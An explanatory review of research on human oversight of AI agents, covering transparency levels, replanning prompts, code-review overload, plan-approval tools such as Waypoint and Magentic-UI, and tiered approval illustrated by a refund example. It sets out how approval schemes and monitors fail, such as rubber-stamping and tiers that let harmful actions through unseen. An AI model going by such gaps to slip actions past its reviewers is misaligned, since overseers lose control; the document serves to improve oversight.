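A longer plan is worth the reviewer's time if the extra detail helps them judge it. Researchers who study this often use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's older account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is around them, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next. The model sorts what an agent can tell a person into three matching levels. Level 1 covers what the agent proposes to do, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds what it predicts will happen and how uncertain it is.

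For the shop, level 1 is the original dozen-line plan. Level 2 might add that the agent chose to change the customer table because the login page reads addresses from there. Level 3 might add that customers should stay logged in, and that the agent hasn't checked whether other parts of the system use the old address. That last line would prompt the developer to check the invoices, but the agent can only write it if it keeps track of what it hasn't checked.

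*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the most encouraging result. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. They performed better when the agent was more transparent, and they neither reported more workload nor took longer to respond. According to Mercado and colleagues, earlier research had also found that transparency improved performance and the calibration of trust, but with more work and slower responses.

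Other experiments suggest that the kind of detail matters as much as the amount. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while doing other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, which needed the participant's approval. Some suggestions were wrong, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted them.

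In the first experiment, people had information about events on their current route but not on the alternative. Those who saw the agent's reasoning accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But when the agent added ambiguous information, people became complacent again, performed worse and calibrated their trust less well. In the second experiment, people had information about both routes. The agent's reasoning made little difference, and performance depended more on individual differences.

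This makes sense if reasons mainly help a reviewer who lacks the facts. A reviewer who can see both routes can compare them without being told why the agent prefers one. Ambiguous detail gives her more to interpret without making either choice clearer, so she may leave the decision to the agent. Wright and colleagues recommend caution about how much reasoning to reveal, and suggest that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm. For a coding agent, that might mean linking to the code that reads a customer's email address instead of adding another paragraph on why the plan is sound.

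In the second experiment, the ambiguous information also appeared to make people decide faster. An overloaded reviewer may therefore spend less time on a plan, and a team that looks only for slow responses would miss the overload. A clear explanation can also speed up approval, so decision times are informative only alongside a count of the flawed plans that people accepted.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) found a clearer rise in workload, measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, among online participants who monitored several drones. Mental demand, time pressure and effort all rose when several events happened at once and at least one drone responded wrongly, whichever style of explanation people saw. The researchers conclude that workload grows with the number of autonomous actions and explanations, but people also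 had more emergencies to follow, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the growth came from the explanations. A more concise format, which paired each event with the drone's response, reduced the overload and helped people tell the drones' actions apart.

People in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study also reported more mental demand when they could edit plans, but some of that extra work came from editing rather than reading. Designers can save reading time by hiding or layering detail, but this won't reduce the number of plans to review. The National Academies point out that transparency helps only once a person is looking at the system, so explanations don't help a reviewer whose attention is elsewhere.

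### How often should a planner ask?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the number of plans directly between 2010 and 2012. Their planners were optimisation programs that produced schedules for unmanned vehicles. But like the developer with eight agents, the operators could not consider new plans nearly as fast as they were produced.

One operator supervised several vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. When the planner found a schedule that it rated higher than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could then compare the two schedules and accept, reject or modify the new one. The vehicles kept following the last approved schedule in the meantime, so ignoring a prompt didn't stop the work.

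Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often operators received prompts to replan: at most once every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised workload and ultimately made the whole system perform worse. Some operators ignored the prompts and requested new plans at a rapid rate of their own, which increased their workload. They also used the vehicles less effectively than operators who worked with the planner.

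Even the slowest of these rates is faster than the developer's 24 plans an hour. But an operator could compare two schedules on a purpose-built display, which is probably much quicker than reading a software plan. The experiment supports the general claim that asking too often does harm, but a developer can't use it to decide how many coding agents to run.

One possible remedy is to let operators choose how often the planner notifies them. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that they could set to any interval from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, each starting at a different one of the earlier intervals.

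Participants used the dial in 62% of sessions, but its starting point strongly influenced the settings they chose. When it started at 30 seconds, 12 of the 29 never touched the dial, and the median setting over the session was still 30 seconds. When it started at 120 seconds, the median was 93, because many people found two minutes too long to wait, which the researchers suspect was due to boredom.

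With the dial, operators were busy for about the same share of the time whatever the starting interval, whereas a short fixed interval had made them busier in the earlier experiment. But those who started at 30 seconds still found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, and the dial did not improve performance overall.

It is hard to say why the short interval did harm. Operators opened the schedule comparison about equally often whichever of the three intervals they started with, so those who started with the short one weren't reviewing more plans. The prompts themselves may have broken their concentration, but then people who chose longer intervals should have done better, and Clare and colleagues found no significant correlation between the average setting and any measure of performance.

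Whatever the cause, when few people adjust a control much, its default setting matters. The control may also fail when the reviewer most needs it. The National Academies warn that operators who can adjust automation themselves sometimes become too busy to do so.

### Settling the goals first

The same group also tried to make each plan easier to judge by giving the planner better instructions. In most planners of the time, programmers set each goal's weight in advance, so an operator with different priorities had to check and correct the results. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) compared fixed goals with goals the operator could change during a mission, in an experiment with 30 participants.

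Operators who could choose several goals at once had more spare mental capacity and a better grasp of the situation, and rated their own performance highest. Their overall workload and performance didn't differ significantly from those of operators with fixed goals. Operators who could choose only one goal at a time did better at that goal, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke mission rules, for example by destroying a target without permission. A reviewer who clearly states one priority may get plans that are easy to approve but neglect everything she didn't mention.

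*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes a system in which the operator chose where to search and which tasks to include, and had to approve any use of weapons. The planner decided which vehicle did what and when each one refuelled. It could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second, and the vehicles could swap tasks without human approval. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. The operators could contribute a great deal without reading every assignment, at least in a mission where it mattered little which vehicle did a task. In AtomicOrchid, by contrast, swapping people between tasks caused trouble.

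### An agent that advises the operator

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that added a second agent to help the person keep up. One operator supervised six drones that searched a simulated town for missing people. The operator had to check possible sightings, deal with faulty drones and adjust how each area was searched. The advising agent estimated the long-term benefit of the available actions and recommended up to three, which the operator could ignore.

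With the advice, people found 20% more targets and the drones covered 26% more ground. Workload on the NASA-TLX scale did not differ significantly (57.5 with the agent, 58.9 without it). The agent added messages to the screen, but most of them identified which existing alert to handle next, so they may have saved as much effort as they took to read. An earlier version of the screen put the advice in a separate tab, and operators trying to keep up with the drones' alerts often missed it.

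Participants thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent, compared with 6.83 without it. This is an increase in confidence, not in measured capacity, because nobody flew more than six. Barr and colleagues cite research in which experienced operators already struggled with three drones in complex settings. They also tested only for improvement. If they had tested for a change in either direction, the gains in targets and estimated drones would have fallen just outside the usual threshold for significance, though the gain in area covered would easily have remained significant.

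Giving an operator a seventh drone because of that answer would be unwise. The agent made six drones easier to manage, but if a company adds drones until the operator is as busy as before, the benefit to her judgement may disappear.

### Twice as many code changes

The best evidence against worrying too much about overload comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

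If human review had been keeping out a lot of bad code, one might expect that share to rise as reviewers fell behind. They did fall behind. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The changes were also longer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
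| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These figures suggest that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed work. If the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with comments grew to about 1.7 times. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about a tenth more. The researchers similarly found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers are unlikely to have found time to read twice as much, in larger pieces, at the same depth.

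The company moved much of the reviewing to software and let human review become less thorough, so it didn't show that people can review twice as much. The shift may have been a good decision, since the automated reviewers may have caught as much as people did before. It is also possible that human review had never prevented many reverts.

Human review has also become thinner in other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. For the developers it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so part of the gap reflects who these developers are.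 Human comments per line of code roughly halved over the period.

Some reviewers use AI to cope with overload. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. Most apparently wanted to get through each review faster, which reduces the reading load but not the number of reviews.

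### What a revert rate misses

To revert a change, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If people examine less code, they may notice fewer problems, and the revert rate can stay flat for that reason alone.

The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays the same. If a team goes from two reverts in 100 pull requests to four in 200, the rate is still 2%, but users have encountered twice as many bad changes. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level while pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the rate fell but there were still more reverts.

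Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while new features rose to 2.1 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones made by AI. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the week or two after an AI-written change, but they treat this as only suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

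They read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. They also say that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Both measures would probably miss the shop's invoice problem. The new email form works, so nobody has a reason to revert it. By the time a customer reports a missing invoice, other changes may depend on the form. A developer would then repair the link to the invoices in a new pull request, which counts towards the team's output.

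## What should the approval screen show, and what should it let the reviewer do?

The developer missed the shop's invoice problem partly because every line of the plan looked equally certain. She had no quick way to tell what the agent had checked and what it had guessed. A better screen could help her spend her limited time on the lines most likely to be wrong.

### A plan that labels its guesses

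Felder and colleagues built their tool, Waypoint, around this idea. It extends the code editor Visual Studio Code and works with existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its instructions tell the agent how to research and write a plan. While planning, the agent may read code, run checks and ask the developer questions, but the plan is the only project file it may write.

The plan starts with the intended result and what it leaves out. It then lists the code, documents and outside systems that the agent inspected, and those it couldn't reach. At the shop, the developer might have noticed that the billing code wasn't on the list. She would still have had to spot the omission, but she knows which parts of the shop matter and could have checked the list for them fairly quickly.

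The agent labels each assumption according to the evidence behind it. If the evidence is in the code, the label includes the file name. Otherwise, the agent labels the assumption as coming from a named outside source, awaiting a check later in the plan, or being an assertion. Unless the evidence is in the code, the plan must also either link to a test that will settle the question or describe what happens if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the shop's agent assumed, without searching, that nothing else looks customers up by their email address. It would have to label this an assertion and add that some records might become impossible to find.

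The agent can only label assumptions it has written down, so after finishing a draft it rereads the plan for assumptions it made but never stated. In a second pass, it shortens the part the reviewer will see and replaces copied code with links.

The approval screen should show important decisions with the agent's reasons and the alternatives it rejected, which Claude Code's planning instructions leave out. The agent can flag a decision that departs from the request, the existing code or common practice, or that affects security.

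Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance tests, a checklist of pass-or-fail conditions for the finished work. If software can check a condition, the plan gives the command to run and the expected result. Only a person may tick off conditions that need human judgment, such as whether a page looks right.

Waypoint folds the lists of edits and commands that the agent needs but the reviewer usually doesn't. She can open any folded block, and the agent still receives the whole file. Clicking a file name opens the code beside the plan.

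To object, the developer selects text and comments on it, or marks the comment as affecting the whole plan. She can also reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or change the acceptance tests. "Send back" combines her comments and changes into one request. The agent then writes a new version, and the old one stays available with its comments. Assumptions, decisions and tests keep the same identifiers across versions, so she can see how the agent handled each objection. Work starts only when she clicks "Accept plan".

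Anything she doesn't challenge stands. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because a long series of compulsory confirmations could itself teach people to rubber-stamp.

### Sixteen developers try it

Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex in a study of 16 developers, eight for each agent. Each developer planned two features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, one with Waypoint and one with their agent's plan mode. One feature was a trash folder for deleted bookmarks, and the other let users reorder a list of bookmarks by hand. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and tools. Developers decided for themselves when a plan was good enough for an agent to carry out alone.

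Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with plan mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Developers started 21 rounds of revision with each, but their messages contained 83 separate requests and comments with Waypoint and 54 with plan mode.

| What the developer wanted | Waypoint | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence that the work is right | 20 | 6 |
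| An answer to a question | 17 | 11 |
| A correction or addition to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| More detail about something in the plan | 8 | 3 |
| To approve a particular part | 8 | 0 |
| A different layout or wording | 7 | 12 |
| A different way of building the feature | 6 | 7 |
| To direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |

Developers asked for tests or corrected the software's behaviour 35 times with Waypoint and 13 times with plan mode, where they put more of their effort into getting a readable plan. Waypoint's longer reviews could account for much of this difference, since developers made one such request every eight minutes with Waypoint and one every ten with plan mode. The checklist probably also prompted some of the requests for tests by giving developers a place to add them. These requests may have been just as useful, but a team that allows eight minutes per plan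 shouldn't expect nearly three times as many with Waypoint.

Developers felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.25) and found it much easier to give feedback on a specific part of the plan (4.71, compared with 2.86). None of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings differed significantly, even though reviewing with Waypoint took twice as long.

Fifteen of the 16 developers said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But when they answered three questions from memory about the code and their plan, their scores didn't differ significantly between the two tools. The paper doesn't report the scores, and a test with 16 people and three questions could easily have missed a modest improvement.

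### Did they catch more flaws?

The study doesn't show that they did. Nobody planted flaws in the plans or counted the ones already there, so the share of flaws caught with each tool is unknown.

The most promising sign is that developers corrected or added required behaviour about twice as often with Waypoint. Some of these changes probably fixed real flaws, but others improved a plan that had nothing wrong with it. For example, one developer asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the number of days left shown on screen, though the task had listed automatic clean-up as optional. When agents later built all 32 plans, every result passed the researchers' tests of required behaviour, and so did 16 versions built without a plan. Either the plans contained few serious flaws in that behaviour, or the agents corrected them while building.

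Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 compared with 3.38) and trusted the tool more (3.81 compared with 3.25). Their extra confidence was justified only if they had removed more flaws; otherwise, the screen made them overconfident. Chance may have contributed to these differences, which are among the weaker results in a long list of ratings that the researchers tested one by one.

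*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a closer test of accuracy, gives some reason to doubt that pairing assumptions with evidence makes reviewers more accurate. When someone selected a requirement or assumption, its display highlighted the matching text and scrolled to the matching screenshot. The display made people faster and more confident but not more accurate. They were checking finished work, so the result may not apply to plans. But finished work gives reviewers more evidence to look at than a plan does, and better access to that evidence still didn't improve their accuracy.

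Waypoint is probably worth its extra ten minutes for a large or risky change, where 14 of the 16 developers said it made them more confident. One of them preferred the faster ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

### How much detail to show at once

Waypoint has two layers of detail, visible and folded. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display with five layers, which a fighter pilot uses to supervise a group of drones while doing other work. A planner proposes missions, and the pilot compares, adapts and selects them.

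The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, used an abstraction hierarchy to decide what to show. This method from the 1980s describes a system in levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. The researchers worked out the levels with military pilots. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented equivalent for the shop.

| Level | What the pilot's display covers | What a shop's display might cover |
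|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the whole mission | Customers can safely change their email address |
| 2 | Compliance with objectives; risk | The new form works; nothing else breaks |
| 3 | Tasks, timing and use of resources; risk to the pilot's aircraft, the drones and friendly forces; risk of accidents | Login, orders, confirmation messages and invoices all work |
| 4 | Flight and weapon performance | Which parts of the system read the address |
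| 5 | Engines, hydraulics and other components | Files, database fields and commands |

The top three levels are always on the screen, and the pilot clicks an icon to see more. Grey icons mean all is well, while yellow and red ones mark moderate and serious problems. If a missile system appears near the target, for instance, the icon for risk to the drones may turn red, and the planner offers two alternative plans. The pilot can see both beside the current plan, with the same icons for each. The pilot can also compare their routes on the map and their timetables below the map.

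Levels based on purpose could help reviewers notice omissions, which are hard to spot. Level 3 has a natural place for "invoices still work", which a list of files to edit lacks. Someone at the shop still has to think of invoices, but a person from billing could add them to the hierarchy once, and every later plan would have to account for them.

However, the summary can mislead. In one example, the display shows 40% overall success for a plan with 60% compliance with the objectives and 80% risk. Ernst and colleagues don't give the formula, but averaging 60% with 20% (100% minus the risk) gives 40%. By that formula, a plan with 80% compliance and 100% risk would also score 40%, although few pilots would consider the two equally good. The display partly avoids this problem by showing compliance and risk directly under the total.

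A more serious weakness is that the colours depend on the planner's estimates. If the planner has no information about a danger, the icon stays grey and the pilot has no reason to click it. In earlier simulations, airline and drone pilots using this kind of display accurately identified abnormal conditions, but noticing a condition the system has failed to detect is harder. Ernst and colleagues have not yet tested the new display with fighter pilots.

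Folding detail away carries a similar risk in Waypoint, because the agent decides what to fold. If the agent fails to identify a change to the customer table as dangerous, it may fold that change away with the routine edits. A team could reduce this risk by requiring certain subjects, such as payments and customer records, to always stay visible.

### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations meant to help people judge a plan can also lead people to accept bad advice. Felder and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, correct or not. One likely reason, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, is that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and so examine its advice less closely.

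Explanations have also helped. They raised accuracy in the robot puzzle, and people supervising a convoy accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the agent's reasoning and lacked information about the other route. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

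In the shop example, the agent could explain that the change is safe because nothing else depends on the email address. To check that, the developer would have to search the whole system herself, so she will probably accept the claim without checking. The agent could instead list every place where the code reads the address, with a link to each line. The list contains less reasoning than the explanation, but she could check it in a minute or two, and if the search was complete, it would include the invoices.

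Felder and colleagues also cite evidence that naming sources can improve people's calibration. This supports Waypoint's practice of attaching a file name to an assumption, if reviewers sometimes open the file. Reviewers who never open it may be reassured by the file name alone, just as they may be by a fluent paragraph.

It is less clear whether an explanation should be complete. According to Ghosh and colleagues, leaving out part of the reasoning can reduce overreliance because people have to fill the gap themselves. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which showing the AI's full solution reduced reliance on wrong answers more than showing part of it, though both did better than no explanation. Deliberate gaps would also make a plan awkward to approve, since the reviewer couldn't tell them from accidental ones.

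### Should the screen make the reviewer think first?

Deliberate friction is the other contested remedy. The strictest kind hides the machine's answer until the person has committed to their own. *AI Watchdog* reports that such features have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks that call for a single decision. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with AI advice. Three kinds of friction failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern holds generally, friction may help least with the reviewers who are most inclined to skim.

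Committing to a judgement first is also far more work for a plan than for a yes-or-no question, because the reviewer would have to write her own plan. Answering questions about the agent's plan takes much less effort. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, where questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, participants saw the plan and a draft and rated how ready both were to use before the questions appeared. One group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed to include it, by picking from a list or writing their own answer. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Both groups had to consider only one step, out of six in most tasks, and no answer counted as wrong. They then rated the plan and draft again.

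Three of the five tasks contained a planted flaw. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. The researchers didn't design the study to compare these flaws, so it can't show whether the questions help people notice a missing step, which is the flaw in the shop's plan.

Participants also answered the questions for only five tasks, in a session of about an hour, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. A developer who sees the same multiple-choice question on her fiftieth plan may just click the first option. Varying the questions or asking them only for risky plans might delay this.

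Waypoint's designers preferred not to make any questions compulsory. Items stand unless the reviewer challenges them, which saves effort, but a reviewer who has considered ten assumptions and agrees with them all leaves the same record as one who has read none. Requiring a tick for each assumption wouldn't fix this, because reviewers could tick them without reading. A compromise would be to require an answer to one question, about the riskiest unsupported assumption, and leave the rest optional. Nobody seems to have tested that on coding plans.

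User surveys are unlikely to show how much friction is right. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research in which the features that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The high ratings for Waypoint are therefore weak evidence that it improves people's judgement.

### Revising the plan during the work

Some mistakes, like the badly chosen itineraries for the trip to Japan, arise only while the agent carries out the plan. With Waypoint, the developer accepts the plan and leaves the agent to work. Two other systems keep the plan open to changes until the work is done.

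*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists who want an agent to search and summarise research papers. The scientist highlights a question in a document, and the agent offers several plans. The plan she chooses becomes an editable list in the document. She can assign each step to the agent or to herself, for example by having the agent search for papers while she connects their ideas. She can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. After each step, she can correct the result, for instance by removing irrelevant papers before the agent summarises them. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

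Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chatbot that used the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot, but their ratings for ease of use and usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session only inspecting output, compared with 54% with the chatbot, and spent more time correcting or completing steps. They edited about a third of the steps.

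In the lab study, most participants gave every step to the agent, even those that Cocoa had assigned to them. Some were curious about what it could do, and one said they didn't have time to do steps themselves. When seven of the participants used Cocoa for their own research for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially decisions about strategy and originality. This suggests that people use such controls differently when they care about the result, though seven volunteers are too few to show how common that is.

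Automatic replanning saves work, but it also replaces steps the scientist has already read. She then has to review the new steps, and may not if she sees them as a result of her own edit. Some participants also wanted to keep the old steps because the results were still useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting users branch a plan, so they can try a new version without losing the previous one. Their study didn't measure how many flaws people caught.

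*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that performs tasks on the web and with files. The agent first asks about anything unclear in the request, then proposes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a chat or press "Accept Plan". While the agent works, the user can pause it, change later steps or take over the browser. If the agent decides the plan is no longer working, it must get the user's approval for a new one. It also asks before any action its developers marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a second model decides whether to ask about doubtful cases.

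Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of this help with a simulated user, a language model that commented on plans and answered the agent's questions. The agent alone got 30.3% of 162 test questions right. With a simulated user that had seen a human-written solution plan for each question, it got 51.9% right. But the simulated user answered for the agent when the agent failed to, on 18% of the questions, so much of the 22-point gain could come from those answers and not from better plans. The simulated user also responded to every plan it received, so the result doesn't show how well people who skim plans would do.

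Twelve real users tried Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. Seven often edited the plans, usually to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known. Five complained that plans were wordy or crammed several ideas into one step, and three found that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes. Three thought it excessive to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves, but the second approval also lets users check whether the agent understood the request.

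A live view of the work didn't always lead people to correct mistakes. One user saw the agent looking up an aquarium's prices on an unofficial website, realised that this defeated the purpose, and carried on, saying "I'm just gonna trust it." *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, which found that the method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

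Revising a plan during the work makes most sense when early results should shape later steps, as in a literature search, or when the work involves choices that only the user can make. A developer running eight agents would do better to settle each plan once, if the task allows it, because every revised plan interrupts her again.

### Feedback on the reviewer's own edits

All these systems give reviewers more ways to change a plan, including ways that make it worse. The AtomicOrchid coordinator who replaced three of the planner's four targets got no warning that this would send players towards the radioactive cloud.

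Fischer and colleagues propose that the planner comment on possible problems with such edits. It could also simulate the edited plan and show the coordinator at least one likely outcome. The planner already had a forecast of the cloud and the players' positions, so it might have been able to show that a pair would reach their target too late. Fischer and colleagues also suggest showing the planner's later assignments, which it calculated but the coordinators never saw. The coordinator wanted to fetch the distant targets first. If the screen had shown when the planner had scheduled someone to fetch them, he might have left the plan alone or had a better reason to change it.

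They have not tested either idea, and both could backfire. In one case, the planner's data wrongly listed two players as available when they were already walking to a target, and a coordinator rightly stopped the planner from redirecting them. A simulation based on the same data could have shown his correction as a mistake, and a less confident coordinator might have backed down. The feedback should therefore include the data behind the forecast. If the screen had listed the two players as standing idle, he could have seen from the map that this was wrong.

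Too many comments would also add to the coordinator's load, as Fischer and colleagues recognise. The planner could comment only when an edit made the forecast much worse.

Coding agents may need this kind of feedback too, because they seem to adopt almost anything a reviewer asks for. In the Waypoint study, developers made 127 requests and comments about the content of plans. The accepted plans reflected 111 of them, the agents settled another 14 without changing the plan, and two requests went unmet. Felder and colleagues didn't assess whether the changes improved the plans, and some may not have, since people in the experiment with everyday tasks made sound plans worse on average. If the shop's developer misremembers how the invoices work and asks for an unnecessary step, the agent should tell her what the step would break before adding it to the plan.

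## Which decisions should reach a person, and when?

A reviewer can read only so many requests, however good the approval screen is. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent with no limits. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical filters, one sending a reviewer five actions a day and the other 500. The second is safer only if the reviewer is still reading carefully at the 400th action.

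### Fourteen refunds

Suppose a fault at the online shop charged some customers twice on Tuesday. An employee asks an agent to find the duplicate charges, refund them and email the customers. The agent searches the payment records and finds 14 duplicates of $40 each. For each one it looks up the order, sends a refund and writes an email, for a total of 43 actions including the initial search.

The agent makes two mistakes. Thirteen of the charges are real duplicates, with two payments for one order, but the other customer bought the same lamp twice, so those two payments are for separate orders. Then the payment service is slow to confirm a refund that has gone through, so the agent sends it again, and that customer receives $80.

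If the employee has to approve every step, she answers 44 prompts, including one for the repeated refund. At 30 seconds each, that takes 22 minutes. Both mistakes are among the prompts, but the one for the lamp looks like the 13 other refunds, and retrying after an error looks sensible.

With plan approval, she makes one decision. If the plan is a single line about refunding 14 duplicates for $560, she can't notice the lamp. If it lists the order numbers, the lamp is the only row with two, which is easier to see in a list than across 14 separate prompts. Either way, she can't catch the repeated refund, because it happens after she approves.

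Tiered approval sorts actions by risk. In AWS's suggested baseline, the agent can read freely, one person approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. With these tiers, the shop's agent runs its 15 searches and lookups without approval, but the employee still has 29 decisions to make about refunds and emails. If the shop then exempts standard emails and refunds under $50, she has no decisions left, and both mistakes go through.

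| Scheme | Decisions | The lamp | The repeated refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 44 | Looks like the other refunds | Looks like a sensible second try |
| Approve the plan | 1 | Visible if the plan lists order numbers | Happens after approval |
| Tiers, with a prompt for each refund and email | 29 | Looks like the other refunds | Looks like a sensible second try |
| Tiers, with small refunds and standard emails exempt | 0 | Nobody sees it | Nobody sees it |
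| Approve the list, with limits | 2 | Visible if the list has order numbers | Breaks a limit, so she sees it |

In the last row, the employee approves the list of refunds and the wording of the email together. The shop's software then allows one refund per order and $560 in total, and refers anything beyond that to her.

The two mistakes cost the shop only $80, so it might reasonably decide that catching them isn't worth 22 minutes of anyone's time. The limits matter more if the agent's way of finding duplicates is wrong. An exemption for small refunds applies to each refund separately, so an agent that mistook 1,400 ordinary payments for duplicates could give away $56,000 without asking anyone for approval.

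### Five ways to save attention

The refund schemes use some of the main ways to reduce what a reviewer has to read. Each removes a different kind of work.

| Method | Load it removes | Flaw it may let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan once | Prompts during the work | Mistakes that arise while the agent carries out the plan |
| Sort actions by stakes and reversibility | Prompts about harmless actions | A dangerous action in the wrong tier, or many small ones that add up |
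| Batch questions | Interruptions and the time to recover context | One bad item in a long list |
| Set limits in advance | Repeated decisions of the same kind | A bad action that stays within the limits |
| Let an automated check pass routine actions | Most of the remaining prompts | Harm that the check can't see, or wrongly thinks the user authorised |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the worst actions, allows the harmless ones, and leaves the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the agent notifies the user and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. It also suggests that the software could learn the tiers from the user's behaviour, for example by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves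 them. That is fine for web searches, but if a user approved everything without reading it, the software would learn to stop asking about anything.

Some decisions are better left to a person every time. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can read logs and work on the user's project files without asking. But they always ask before submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

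Sorting actions into tiers is harder than it looks. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that people should review only actions that are high-impact or uncertain. The second criterion helps only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and the shop's agent detected none about the lamp.

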